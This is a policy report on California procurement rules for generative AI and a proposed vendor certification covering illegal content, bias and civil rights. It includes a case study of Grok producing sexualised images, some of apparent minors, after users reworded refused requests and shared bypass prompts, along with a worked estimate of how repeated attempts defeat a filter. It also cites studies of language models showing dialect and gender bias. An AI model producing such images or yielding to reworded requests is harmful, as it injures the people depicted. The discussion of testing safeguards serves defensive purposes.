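Newsom also wanted state employees to have access to approved GenAI tools. On 1 July, CDT opened Poppy to departments across the state, after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments. Poppy gives employees access to several companies' models through one state-run platform. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) credits the project to the 2023 order and does not mention the 2026 one. Poppy does what the newer order asks for, but it would probably have existed anyway. CDT had opened another route on 30 June. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process* (2026) lets public bodies buy low-risk office tools from contracts that CDT has already negotiated.

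Poppy could change who has to deal with a certification if the state later adopts one. CDT tells departments they do not need to choose a vendor, run a procurement or carry out a security review to use Poppy. A company whose model is available through Poppy might need to sign the certification form only once, for CDT, while one that sells directly to 20 departments might have to include it in 20 bids.

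Newsom asked in 2026 for more generative AI training, with help from companies and nonprofits, but there is little evidence on whether the California Department of Technology added any. On 30 July its website had pages for "Generative AI Training" and a "Gen AI Bootcamp", but those courses could predate the request, because Newsom had already ordered such training in 2023.

The public document closest to the State Digital Strategy is the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *2026 Roadmap for Envision 2026*. Envision 2026 is the state's multi-year technology plan, and the roadmap was already online before Newsom signed the order. On 31 July, three days after the deadline, CDT announced a new phase of the state's cybersecurity plan, which is separate from the Digital Strategy. Since 2026 is almost over, CDT may be saving the GenAI update for the plan that follows Envision 2026.

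### The change of governor

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom on 4 January 2027. The order does not end then, because it has no expiry date and a California governor's orders generally continue until a later governor withdraws or replaces them. The California Department of Technology still lists technology orders from three earlier governors, the oldest from 1999, although some have surely lost their practical importance.

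Becerra can therefore keep, change or cancel the order. If Newsom has not decided on the certifications by January, the decision passes to Becerra, because the order directs the departments to advise "the Governor" without naming one. If DGS has put a certification into its purchasing rules by then, cancelling the order would not automatically remove it. DGS would have to change the rules, and signed contracts would keep their terms unless both sides agreed to amend them.

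Becerra has made no known statement about N-5-26 or its certifications. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes his response in November to the recommendations on AI safety law that Newsom had released. He called them "a starting point" and promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards and independent verification. He added, "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety."

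Becerra was talking about the developers of the most powerful models, so his words are a poor guide to his purchasing policy, but they are in some tension with the self-certification in paragraph 1. He could decide that a self-written statement is too weak and ask for independent evidence. He could accept such statements for ordinary software and use outside assessors only for the riskiest models, or leave the matter alone while he works on legislation. Any of these would be consistent with what he has said.

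### How to check the current status

When California last imposed new GenAI duties on vendors, the change was easy to recognise. *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases*, a California Department of General Services bulletin dated 20 February 2025, named the executive order and the exact items in it that the department was carrying out. It also identified the chapter of the State Contracting Manual that had changed, chapter 23 of volume 2. The new requirements took effect that day, and buyers had until 20 March to put them fully into practice.

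The California Department of Technology issued a matching policy letter, *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025), on the same day. The California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025) explains that DGS made it the bidder's or contractor's duty to give notice of GenAI and added GenAI language to the state's General Terms and Conditions. DGS labelled the new version "GTC 02/2025", so the date showed whether a contract used the new terms. It also updated its separate provisions for goods and for IT, but had not yet added the language to its terms for universities.

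A binding AI certification would probably leave similar traces. These are the places to look, with the position in mid-2026 as a starting point:

- DGS purchasing bulletins. Bulletin P-02-26, the California Department of General Services' *Launch of Pulse digital magazine* (2026), came out on 9 July and had nothing to do with AI safeguards.
- Chapter 23 of the State Contracting Manual, and the version date on the General Terms and Conditions.
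- CDT's technology letters, which announce new IT policy. On 27 June the newest on the California Department of Technology's list was letter 26-01, from February, about security incidents.
- CDT's updates to procedures and standards. The newest on the California Department of Technology's list on 27 July was PS-033, about the office tool contracts.
- The state's general rulebook for departments, which has a subscription for changes on the California Department of General Services' *State Administrative Manual (SAM)* page.

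The two CDT lists date from just before the deadline, so readers can check the current versions for higher numbers. CDT also offers a subscription for policy updates.

Vendors may get some warning. Before an earlier change to its GenAI terms, DGS told technology companies about the draft language in a bulletin and invited them to an online forum with CDT, according to Industry Insider's *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*. A similar notice would be a company's best chance to object to a question it could not honestly answer, but DGS might not have to give one.

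The 2023 order also gives a rough idea of how long this can take. CDT and DGS issued interim rules about six and a half months after Newsom signed it, and updated rules after about 17 months. At the same pace, interim certification rules would have appeared in mid-October 2026, but there has been no public sign of them. Updated rules would arrive around September 2027.

A company with a question about a particular bid should read the solicitation and ask the purchasing officer named in it. If the officer requests an AI safeguards statement, the company can ask which rule requires it, since the department may be asking on its own initiative or under existing GenAI rules.

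Anyone can request the recommendations from DGS and CDT under the California Public Records Act. The departments might refuse to release advice they gave to the Governor, but the wording of a refusal could at least show whether they had sent him any.

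## Buying or selling an AI tool under the rules in force

No new certification is in force, so companies selling GenAI to California in December 2026 still follow rules that DGS and CDT adopted in February 2025. CDT has since added a shorter route for office tools. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025), which is chapter 23 of the State Contracting Manual, contains DGS's rules, and these apply to purchases of any value. CDT's rules are in section 4986 of California's State Administrative Manual (SAM). The California Department of General Services' *February 2026 Revision Summary* (2026) lists one minor change to section 4986, in the part on acceptable use.

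In one hypothetical purchase, a department wants 200 licences for a drafting assistant that helps office staff write newsletters and web pages. In another, a department that pays income assistance wants a tool that briefly summarizes applications and ranks them by urgency, so that caseworkers see the neediest people first.

| Step | Form or record | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Part 1 of the GenAI risk assessment (SIMM 5305-F), or SIMM 150 for simple office tools | Department's chief information officer (CIO) |
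| Disclose GenAI | Written notice to the department, with no set form | Bidder |
| Rate the risk | Same assessment, plus Part 2 of SIMM 5305-F if the risk is moderate or high | CIO and information security officer; their counterparts at the parent agency sign Part 2 |
| Consult CDT | Case in CDT's IT Service Portal | CIO, with a CDT representative |
| Attach terms | Standard contract terms, plus the GenAI Special Provisions if the risk is moderate or high | Purchasing officer, with the CIO and CDT |
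| Place the order | Purchase order or contract; Form 20A for CDT's shared (SITeS) contracts | Purchasing officer |

The steps can overlap. A department that plans to buy GenAI can start the assessment before it has any bids, but if GenAI appears in a bid for something else, the assessment has to wait for that bid. Either way, SAM requires the department to finish the assessment before making the award.

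### Describing the use

When a purchasing officer knows that a purchase will include GenAI, the CIO must confirm before the solicitation comes out that the purchase may go ahead. An email is enough, provided the officer keeps it in the contract file.

The CIO then describes the planned use in Part 1 of SIMM 5305-F, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The CIO first identifies the product's vendor, model, version and licence tier, and states whether it runs in the cloud or on the department's own machines. The CIO also explains how staff do the work now, which parts the GenAI will take over or support, what safeguards will be in place, and which features the department will switch off.

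A few sentences will do for the drafting assistant. The benefits department has more to explain, including how caseworkers currently decide whose application to open first and whether they could overrule the tool's ranking. Since August 2025 the CIO has also had to confirm that the department's labour relations officer has received and reviewed the form, and that officer may well have questions about a tool that reorders caseworkers' work.

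Both departments must also complete a privacy assessment (SIMM 5310-C). Each department, not the vendor, must certify that the purchase complies with state IT policies (SIMM 71B).

If the ranking tool is part of a formal IT project, the department must also follow CDT's project rules for GenAI (SIMM 19H). If the department wants to run a trial first, called a proof of concept, it must use a CDT-approved test environment and only public data. The vendor therefore can't use the trial to show caseworkers how the tool ranks real applications.

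Vendors should also be careful about contacting the CIO during a purchase. DGS requires procurement officials to be involved in any communication between the CIO and a bidder, so that no bidder gets an unfair advantage.

### What the vendor must disclose

Until February 2025, bidders reported their generative AI (GenAI) on a fact sheet called STD 1000. The California Department of Technology announced the end of that form in Technology Letter 25-01, *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025). Vendors can ignore any old copies they find online.

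Bidders must now notify the state in writing if they intend to provide GenAI as a deliverable, which covers both the drafting assistant and the ranking tool. They must also notify it if they intend to use GenAI, including someone else's, to produce all or part of a deliverable in a way that "materially impacts" the functionality of a state system, the risk to the state, or performance of the contract.

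CDT defines a material impact as an effect important enough to influence a decision. Its examples in SAM include using GenAI to write source code, examine data that is not public, or draft reports "without human review". A consultant who uses a chatbot to polish a report and then checks every line may therefore have nothing to disclose, but the boundary is uncertain and disclosure is the safer choice. DGS warns in its required solicitation language that failure to report GenAI may lead to disqualification. It also reserves the right to reject a bid that presents an unacceptable risk.

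DGS has not replaced STD 1000 with another form. It encourages purchasing officers to work out with their CIO how bidders should disclose GenAI, so practice may differ between departments. A useful disclosure would give the product, model, version, licence tier and method of delivery, since the CIO needs those details for the risk assessment. DGS's *Evaluation of Bids/Offers, Contract Award, and GenAI Disclosure* (2025) requires the purchasing officer to involve the CIO before approving a contract with a bidder that has disclosed GenAI.

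These rules apply only to *generative* AI. The hypothetical ranking tool is covered because it writes summaries. A tool that only gave each applicant a score probably wouldn't be, although it could do the same harm to someone it wrongly ranked at the bottom. Departments can also miss risky systems they already have. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported in June that state officials had found six high-risk "AI-like" systems in use, a year after reporting none.

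### How the risk assessment sorts uses

The department's information security officer first judges how much damage would follow if the system's information leaked, if someone altered or destroyed it, or if the system stopped working. This method comes from a federal standard called FIPS 199. The CIO then compares the data and the intended use with a table of risk levels:

- Low risk covers uses without personal or confidential data that either play no part in decisions or support decisions after a qualified person has checked the output against its source. Examples include spam filters, grammar checkers, and tools that make images or marketing copy.
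- Moderate risk covers uses without personal or confidential data that lead to decisions in public programmes, support decisions without an expert check, or involve critical or public-facing systems. Examples include chatbots, code generators and eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance.
- High risk covers any use that processes personal or confidential data, as well as support for decisions that affect public safety, such as how to treat drinking water.

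A use takes the highest risk level that applies to any part of it. The ranking tool is high risk because applications for benefits contain names, addresses and financial details, and it would remain so even if a security officer rated the effect of a breach as low. If the tool worked without personal data, it would be moderate risk, because income assistance is one of the examples at that level.

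The risk table doesn't clearly classify the drafting assistant. Its low-risk examples include content creation tools, but its moderate-risk examples include "drafting organizational documents". The California Department of Technology (CDT) resolves much of this in SIMM 150, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), its short form for low-risk office tools. The form treats document drafting as ordinary office work, although its own table repeats the moderate-risk example. A newsletter outline should be fine on the short form, but a department that wants the assistant to draft its formal policies would be wiser to ask CDT.

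Personal data is more likely to prevent a low-risk rating, because CDT's list of personal information starts with a person's name, and an assistant that reads staff emails will process names constantly. On the short form, CDT suggests turning off automatic reading of emails and banning staff from pasting personal information into prompts. The department must also limit the tool to groups of users who do not work with such data, or complete the full SIMM 5305-F. The same 200 licences could therefore be low risk in a communications office but high risk in a personnel office.

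A vendor may have to help the department meet the short form's other conditions. If the assistant can search the web, the department must restrict it to California government sites. A qualified person must review the output, and the department must be able to trace what GenAI produced. Each form covers one product, and both the CIO and the information security officer sign it.

Some purchases need no assessment, such as office furniture, property leases and surplus goods. The SAM list of exemptions also includes "cloud computing software licenses or subscriptions to access online content". The examples that follow are news, training and digital publications, so this exemption almost certainly does not cover a drafting assistant, even though the first four words could be read as exempting all cloud software.

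### What the assessment covers of the order's three subjects

The benefits department has to complete Part 2 of SIMM 5305-F, but the department buying the drafting assistant does not. Part 2 lists safeguards, and a department must meet every one that applies. It also includes questions about transparency, human oversight and equity. Several of these items overlap with the order's categories of illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

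On illegal content, the department must confirm that the system will not create deepfakes or impersonate people, and that its design avoids "illicit content". CDT describes such content as material that may be controversial, subjective or not widely accepted, which could include much lawful political speech. The requirement does not mention CSAM or NCII by name, so a department could give this confirmation without learning whether the vendor has ever tested its model for either.

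The form covers bias in more detail. The department has to explain whether the output makes decisions on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. That question omits income assistance, although the table of risk levels includes it. Elsewhere in the form, CDT suggests regular bias audits, test cases that represent different groups of people, and a clear way to appeal. These are samples for the department to adapt, so the CIO can choose others.

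On civil rights, the department must confirm that the system will not "improperly" carry out large-scale surveillance or tracking. It must also describe how people can correct or appeal an error, and confirm that a person will check the output for accuracy. The form does not directly address voting, free speech or detention, which the order also lists.

The department answers both parts of the assessment, which ask about its own planned use of the tool. It can ask the vendor for help, but the vendor does not sign the form. Outsiders may never see the answers, because CDT treats a completed assessment as confidential and possibly exempt from public records requests.

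### CDT's review

Under SAM, departments submit the completed SIMM 5305-F to CDT at every risk level. The CIO opens a "New Technology Consultation and Assessment" case in CDT's online portal, and a CDT representative then arranges a secure place for the documents. For moderate and high risk, both the CIO and the agency information officer, who oversees technology for the cabinet-level agency above the department, must sign, according to the State of California's *How to do a risk assessment*.

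If the rating is low, the department can go ahead with the purchase, though CDT may still audit the assessment or call for a consultation. If the rating is moderate or high, the department must consult CDT before the award. SAM calls this step a consultation, not an approval, so the department generally keeps the decision to buy. SAM sets no time limit for CDT's part, and a bid with a short price guarantee could expire during the consultation. A vendor of a high-risk tool therefore has reason to ask when the department plans to open its case.

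For moderate and high-risk uses, the department must also evaluate the vendor, verifying that it follows state policies, privacy law and practices for reducing bias, and that its security measures are sound. The vendor must provide documentation on how it developed and trained the system, including where the datasets came from. The department judges all this partly against the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body.

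### The contract terms

Every new contract includes some GenAI terms, even when neither side expects to use GenAI. For cloud software, these terms are in section 22 of the California Department of General Services' *IT General Provisions* (2025). The vendor must tell the state immediately if it intends to provide or use GenAI in any way that would have required disclosure in the bid. The state can order the vendor to stop providing unreported GenAI. If a failure to disclose or stop has a material impact, the state can treat it as a material breach and end the contract.

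The vendor must also ensure that the GenAI is fair, does not discriminate, and is reasonably designed to prevent harm, offence, danger and breaches of the law. The vendor is liable for any hallucination (false or misleading output with no basis in real data) that harms a deliverable. If the drafting assistant invents a statistic and the department prints it in a newsletter, the vendor could face a claim, even though the department should have checked the text.

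The vendor keeps ownership of the training data it supplies but cannot use the state's non-public data to train or improve GenAI without express written permission.

For the ranking tool, the department would add the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions*, two pages of terms introduced with the other 2025 rules. Under the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, these terms are required when the assessment and CDT consultation indicate moderate or high risk. DGS states the same rule in its manual but adds that the CIO applies the terms "on a case-by-case basis" in consultation with CDT. A vendor should assume they will apply and raise any problem early, because departments cannot change the wording without the state's prior approval.

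These are the main Special Provisions:

- The state can add its own data, including non-public data, to the vendor's training data, and keeps ownership of what it adds. Together with the ban in section 22, this lets a department have a model adapted to its work without letting the vendor reuse the data for other customers.
- Prompts written by the state, and the output they produce, count as state data. Prompts the vendor brought with it stay the vendor's, while those it develops as deliverables under the contract normally become work product, which the general terms govern.
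- The vendor has to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of both its training data and its output over time. It must share the measurements, the methods and the underlying data when the state requests them, and the state can audit them.
- The vendor gives the state reasonable access to security logs free of charge.
- Output that materially affects a deliverable must have a watermark or another digital mark identifying it as GenAI.

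The duty to share the underlying training data could be the hardest to accept. A small company that built the ranking tool on another firm's language model probably has no access to the data behind that model, so it could not share it. Before signing, the company should agree with the department on what "underlying data" means for its product, or get a commitment from the model's developer.

### Placing the order and managing the contract

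The purchasing officer places the order and records it in the state's contract register, starting the item description with "GenAI". The contract manager must then monitor the tool's output for errors, invented content and bias, and watch for GenAI that the vendor has not reported. For the ranking tool, that could mean checking every month whether applicants who write in Spanish end up lower in the queue than others with similar needs.

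If, after purchase, the department turns on GenAI features that its original assessment didn't cover, it has to submit a new assessment. A vendor that adds a chatbot to the drafting assistant in an ordinary update should therefore leave the chatbot off until the department agrees to it.

When a department amends an IT contract from before 2025, DGS requires it to add the definitions and the disclosure duty from section 22. DGS does not require it to add the vendor's duty to provide non-discriminatory GenAI, so some long-running contracts may lack that term.

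### The shorter route through SITeS contracts

The department buying the drafting assistant can avoid much of this work by using a Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) contract. The California Department of Technology (CDT) announced these contracts on 29 June 2026 in *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026), to carry out Executive Order N-30-25. CDT has negotiated the terms in advance for low-risk office tools. Maxwell (2026) reported in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools to State* that Anthropic's Claude was available through CDT's new portal at half price.

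The department reads the user instructions for the chosen vendor's contract, then submits its order on Form 20A to the technology purchasing office of the California Department of Technology (CDT). It must still complete a risk assessment, but the procedure differs from the one in SAM. CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* instructs departments under the Governor's direct authority to keep low-risk assessments on file without sending them to CDT, after which they can buy straight away. They must send moderate and high-risk assessments to CDT and wait for its recommendations. Consultation is mandatory for high-risk uses, and CDT may request it for moderate-risk ones.

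This can confuse a department that follows the instructions on the short form, which date from September 2025 and still call for submission at every risk level. The California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025) repeats that requirement. The sensible reading is that the newer instruction governs SITeS orders and the older one governs everything else. Under that reading, a department that buys the same drafting assistant from a reseller would have to submit a form that it could have kept on file under SITeS.

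Cities, counties and state bodies outside the Governor's direct authority can also use SITeS contracts, but CDT only encourages them to assess the risk. A city could therefore buy the drafting assistant without an assessment, and CDT's instructions would not require it to check whether staff planned to paste in residents' personal details. The city would still have to follow any laws and policies of its own.

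The benefits department probably cannot use this route for its ranking tool. CDT's definition of general office productivity excludes automated decision systems and anything that needs personal data, and the tool falls into at least one of those categories.

### Where a new certification would fit

The simplest place for a new certification would be the bid, next to the GenAI disclosure and the existing civil rights certification. The CIO would then have the vendor's explanation in time for the risk assessment and could use it to answer the question about safeguards. For SITeS contracts, CDT could collect the certification when it negotiates with the vendor.

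Deciding when to request statements would be harder if the state wanted them only for moderate and high-risk uses. A department may not know the risk level until it has read the bids, so it could not always tell bidders in advance whether they had to sign one. It could instead request the statement from the likely winner before the award. It could also require one from every bidder, but that would bring back some of the paperwork that DGS and CDT removed when they retired STD 1000.

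Much of a certification on bias would duplicate duties the ranking tool's vendor already has. The vendor must provide non-discriminatory GenAI, measure bias and allow audits of its results, which is stricter than requiring it to describe its policies. The certification would add more about the company's wider conduct, such as whether it lets other customers use the same model for unlawful surveillance.

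The largest gap is in low-risk purchases. An image generator for posters counts as low risk because the department's use is harmless, so nobody has to complete Part 2 or attach the Special Provisions. Yet image generators are among the easiest products to misuse to make CSAM or NCII. The standard contract terms require the vendor to design its product reasonably well to avoid unlawful effects, but not to explain how it does so. A certification could require that explanation, which would be the first document on the subject in the department's file.

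## Preparing a statement on illegal content, bias and civil rights

A company can start preparing a statement on its AI safeguards now, but it may have to revise the draft. California has not published a form, and DGS and CDT could drop, add or redefine subjects before vendors have to sign anything. For now, the three subjects in paragraph 1 are the best guide to what a form might cover. The work could also help with private customers, because Alston & Bird thinks California's standards could influence the assurances they seek when buying GenAI.

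The order refers to "policies and safeguards", and a vendor should distinguish between them. A policy is a rule about what people may do with a product, and a safeguard makes that rule harder to break. Many companies have a policy against abusive images, but fewer can show what happens when a customer asks for such an image.

Cleary Gottlieb advised companies to begin with a "privileged inventory" of their AI tools and practices, which lawyers supervise so that it can stay confidential. This is a good way to find problems, but a company can't keep a document confidential and also rely on it as evidence. The company will need a second file of dated policies, test results and records that it is willing to show the state.

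### Illegal content

Making or sharing CSAM is a crime regardless of consent. An intimate image of an adult is NCII only if the person did not consent, and software can't determine that from the picture.

*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) is a useful guide to what California considers illegal. Bonta's list includes "facilitating" illegal images as well as creating them. It also covers sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18, so a vendor's promise to block only sexual images of real children would be too narrow.

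A company whose product cannot create or edit images can answer in a sentence, but a company that sells an image generator has to explain much more.

#### Screening training data

Developers usually look for CSAM in training data by matching hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file and that can be used to identify it. The developer calculates a hash for each image it has collected, compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images, and removes any matches before training, without anyone having to look at the images.

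Amazon found a large amount of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its AI training data and removed it before training its models, but did not tell child safety officials where it came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for CSAM reports, received 1.1 million from Amazon's AI services in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records that none contained information anyone could act on. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that this would happen, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon could therefore truthfully state that it screens its data and removes what it finds, but would have trouble supporting a claim that its reports help the police find abusers.

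In explaining a bill on screening, the Office of Senator Cornyn said that many companies do not screen because the datasets are so large. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know whether the developer screened its data. The vendor should ask the developer for written confirmation and, if it gets none, state that it does not know.

Hash matching is also limited to images that are already on a list. All of Amazon's reports concerned known images of real victims and none concerned AI-generated images, according to Stanford CIS. A model can also learn what children look like from harmless photographs and what nudity looks like from legal pornography, and then combine the two, so some developers also remove adult sexual content. A proposed class action accuses xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, of skipping this kind of filtering and alleges that Google and OpenAI do it,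 according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

#### Blocking prompts and outputs

The next safeguards work while someone is using the product. One filter checks the text of the request, and another checks any photograph the user uploads. If the request passes, a third can check the finished image before the user sees it. A vendor should explain which of these it has, since a filter that checks only the request will miss a harmless-sounding request that produces an illegal picture.

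A filter that stops 99% of forbidden requests can still fail against a persistent user. If a user tries 100 differently worded versions of a request, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may do better.

xAI described this pattern when it sued one of its own users in 2026. According to its complaint, Grok refused his requests and he kept submitting altered versions, as The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reported. A vendor's statement should therefore explain what happens after a refusal. Locking an account after a few forbidden requests could do more good than a slightly better filter.

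#### Reporting and removal

Federal law requires internet companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, and a lawsuit accuses Grok's developer of failing to do so adequately (Michigan Public, 2026). The law does not require companies to search for it, so a company that never looks can comply without reporting anything. This makes "we comply with all reporting laws" a weak statement. A better one would explain how the company searches, who reviews what it finds, and what each report contains.

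xAI said in its suit against the user that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and filed more than 73,000 reports with NCMEC. These figures show that xAI detects and reports a lot of material. They don't show how much it misses.

Companies have no similar duty to report NCII to NCMEC, but the federal Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That duty became enforceable in May 2026, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. A platform could support a statement about removal with the number of requests it received and how long it took to act on them.

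#### The limits on testing

A vendor would normally test a filter by trying to beat it, a practice called red teaming. With child sexual abuse material, a successful test could be a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued that current law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers and deters companies from this work, according to Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported that Stanford researchers want Congress to create a legal safe harbor for such tests.

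Until then, a vendor should not claim to have proved that its model cannot make CSAM. With legal advice, it can test parts of the system separately. For example, it can run forbidden requests through the prompt filter with the image generator switched off, or check whether the generator refuses to digitally undress adults who have agreed to the test. The Tech Coalition's industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends imitating abusers' real tactics while staying within legal limits. The vendor can then describe what it tested and what it could not test.

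### What the Grok case would have tested

xAI had written rules against this content long before Grok became notorious for producing it. Its acceptable use policy of 2 January 2025 banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026). X, the social network where many people use Grok, promised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation". In November 2025, xAI could have signed a certification that it prohibited both CSAM and NCII, and the statement would have been true.

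In December, Grok's tools for making and editing images became available to all users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The New York Times's more conservative estimate was 1.8 million over almost the same period. Not all sexualised images are illegal, but even a small share of these totals would be a very large number of illegal images.

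Several safeguards seem to have been weak or missing. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, and KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* describes Virginia's main claims. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. In January it limited image tools on X to paying users, but people could still make sexualized images in Grok's app and on its website. Users also shared prompts that got around the remaining limits.

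These are allegations, and the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. But there is some independent evidence against it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

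California acted early. Bonta opened an investigation in January 2026, and his letter of January 16 gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. One of the laws he relied on, about deepfake pornography, was only two weeks old (CalMatters, 2026). No result of the investigation seems to be public. In November, The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) covered the new suits but said of Bonta's investigation only that he had announced it in January.

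A certification that asked only about policies would have caught none of this. One that asked xAI to explain its safeguards could have caught some of it, provided it included questions like these:

- Do the same limits apply in every place where people can use the model?
- Can a user upload a photograph of a real person and have the model remove the clothes?
- When the company adds a feature, does it update its statement?

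The last question matters most here, because a statement from autumn 2025 would have been out of date by New Year. Even a perfect certification would have had a limited effect, because California would have asked for it only when xAI wanted a state contract, and most of the victims had no connection with state purchasing.

The case also shows why a statement should name the company responsible for each part of a service. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a reseller, a social network and a model developer help deliver a product, a promise from one of them may not bind the others.

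Vendors should be careful with absolute promises too. "Zero tolerance" sounds like a claim about results, even if the company meant to describe its rules. Virginia's legal theory is close to a claim over a false certification. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the state accuses the companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards" and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation.

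A company also needs to control who speaks for it. Baltimore cites a post from Grok's account as evidence that xAI admitted "lapses in safeguards", but the post may be the chatbot's answer to a user. Baltimore also quotes promises about Grok's "spicy mode" from a separate website that may not belong to xAI. A vendor can avoid such confusion by attaching its official policies, with their dates.

### Bias

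The order doesn't define "harmful bias", so a vendor has to choose how to measure it, and two reasonable measures can give opposite results. Suppose a department uses a tool to flag applications for possible fraud, and the vendor compares the results for two groups of applicants. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Group A (200 people) | Group B (250 people) | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
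| Flagged | 30 (15%) | 60 (24%) | 0.63 |
| Cleared | 170 (85%) | 190 (76%) | 0.89 |

A common test is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The fraud tool fails such a test if the vendor compares flag rates, which have a ratio of 0.63, but passes if the vendor compares clearance rates, which have a ratio of 0.89.

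Both calculations are correct. Their results differ because the nine-percentage-point gap between the groups is large relative to 24% but small relative to 85%. The original rule counts a good outcome, being hired, and the closest equivalent here is being cleared. But the harm comes from being flagged, which may delay someone's benefits, and people in Group B are 1.6 times as likely to be flagged. The flag rate is therefore more informative for a tool that flags people. An honest vendor would report both rates, along with the number of people in each group.

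The groups are large enough for the gap to be taken seriously. If the tool flagged both groups at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this big only about 2% of the time. With 20 people in each group, the same percentages would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

A difference in flag rates doesn't prove the tool is making more mistakes about Group B. Suppose investigators confirm fraud in 20 of the 30 flagged cases in Group A and 40 of the 60 in Group B, and that the tool missed no fraud. Two-thirds of the flags in each group are then correct, but the tool has wrongly flagged 10 of the 180 honest people in Group A (5.6%) and 20 of the 210 in Group B (9.5%). The vendor could truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though an honest applicant in Group B was more likely to be flagged.

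A vendor should therefore avoid stating that its product is "free from bias". It can state which outcomes it compared, for which groups, on what data and when, and explain why it chose those measures. The data may be hard to get, since many vendors do not know their customers' race or disability status. Results from one department also may not apply to another with different applicants.

#### What governance adds

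Governance, the other half of the bias item, means giving someone the job of looking for bias and the power to act on it. For the fraud tool, the vendor could name the person who can stop a release, set the acceptable gap before seeing the results, and explain how an applicant's complaint reaches the people who maintain the model.

Language models make this more important because they often produce text that can't simply be scored as pass or fail. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025) took real care records for 617 older people, made versions that differed only in gender, and had several models summarise them. Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more and tended to play down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on the same measures. Newer models have since replaced both, but the method is still useful to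 vendors of tools that summarise benefit applications.

Two models performed very differently on the same records, so a vendor that changes its underlying model can't rely on its old test results. Its governance should include a rule that the company must repeat the tests before releasing a new model to customers.

Tests that only swap names or genders will miss some problems, such as bias against a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though they made positive statements about African Americans when asked directly. If applicants describe their circumstances in their own words, the vendor should also test different ways of writing.

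The law firm Cleary Gottlieb sees a possible conflict between the certification's bias item and federal rules on "unbiased" AI, so a vendor that also sells to the federal government should check its statement against those rules before signing.

### Civil rights

On the civil rights item, a vendor should address its own conduct separately from what it lets its customers do. For a company that sells transcription software, its own conduct includes how long it keeps recordings and whether it gives them to the police without a court order. An employer using the software to secretly record staff would be customer conduct.

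The company can make firm statements about its own conduct and support them with contracts, settings and logs. It usually can't promise that no customer will break the law, but it can state what it prohibits, how it looks for violations and how often it has closed accounts.

Vendors can also use this distinction as an excuse. xAI argued in its suit against the user that he had breached its terms of service and acceptable use policy, according to KEYT. Virginia and Oregon blame the company's own design choices for similar images. The company and the states could each be right about different cases. A vendor that blames customers for misuse should also explain what it did to make that misuse difficult.

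#### How four developers' policies differ

Many vendors build on a model from one of a few large developers and will want to cite that developer's usage policy. The table compares Anthropic's policy of September 2025, OpenAI's of October 2025, Google's generative AI policy of December 2024, and xAI's of January 2025. Developers revise these documents, so a vendor should check for a newer version before relying on one.

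| Developer | Surveillance | Voting | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
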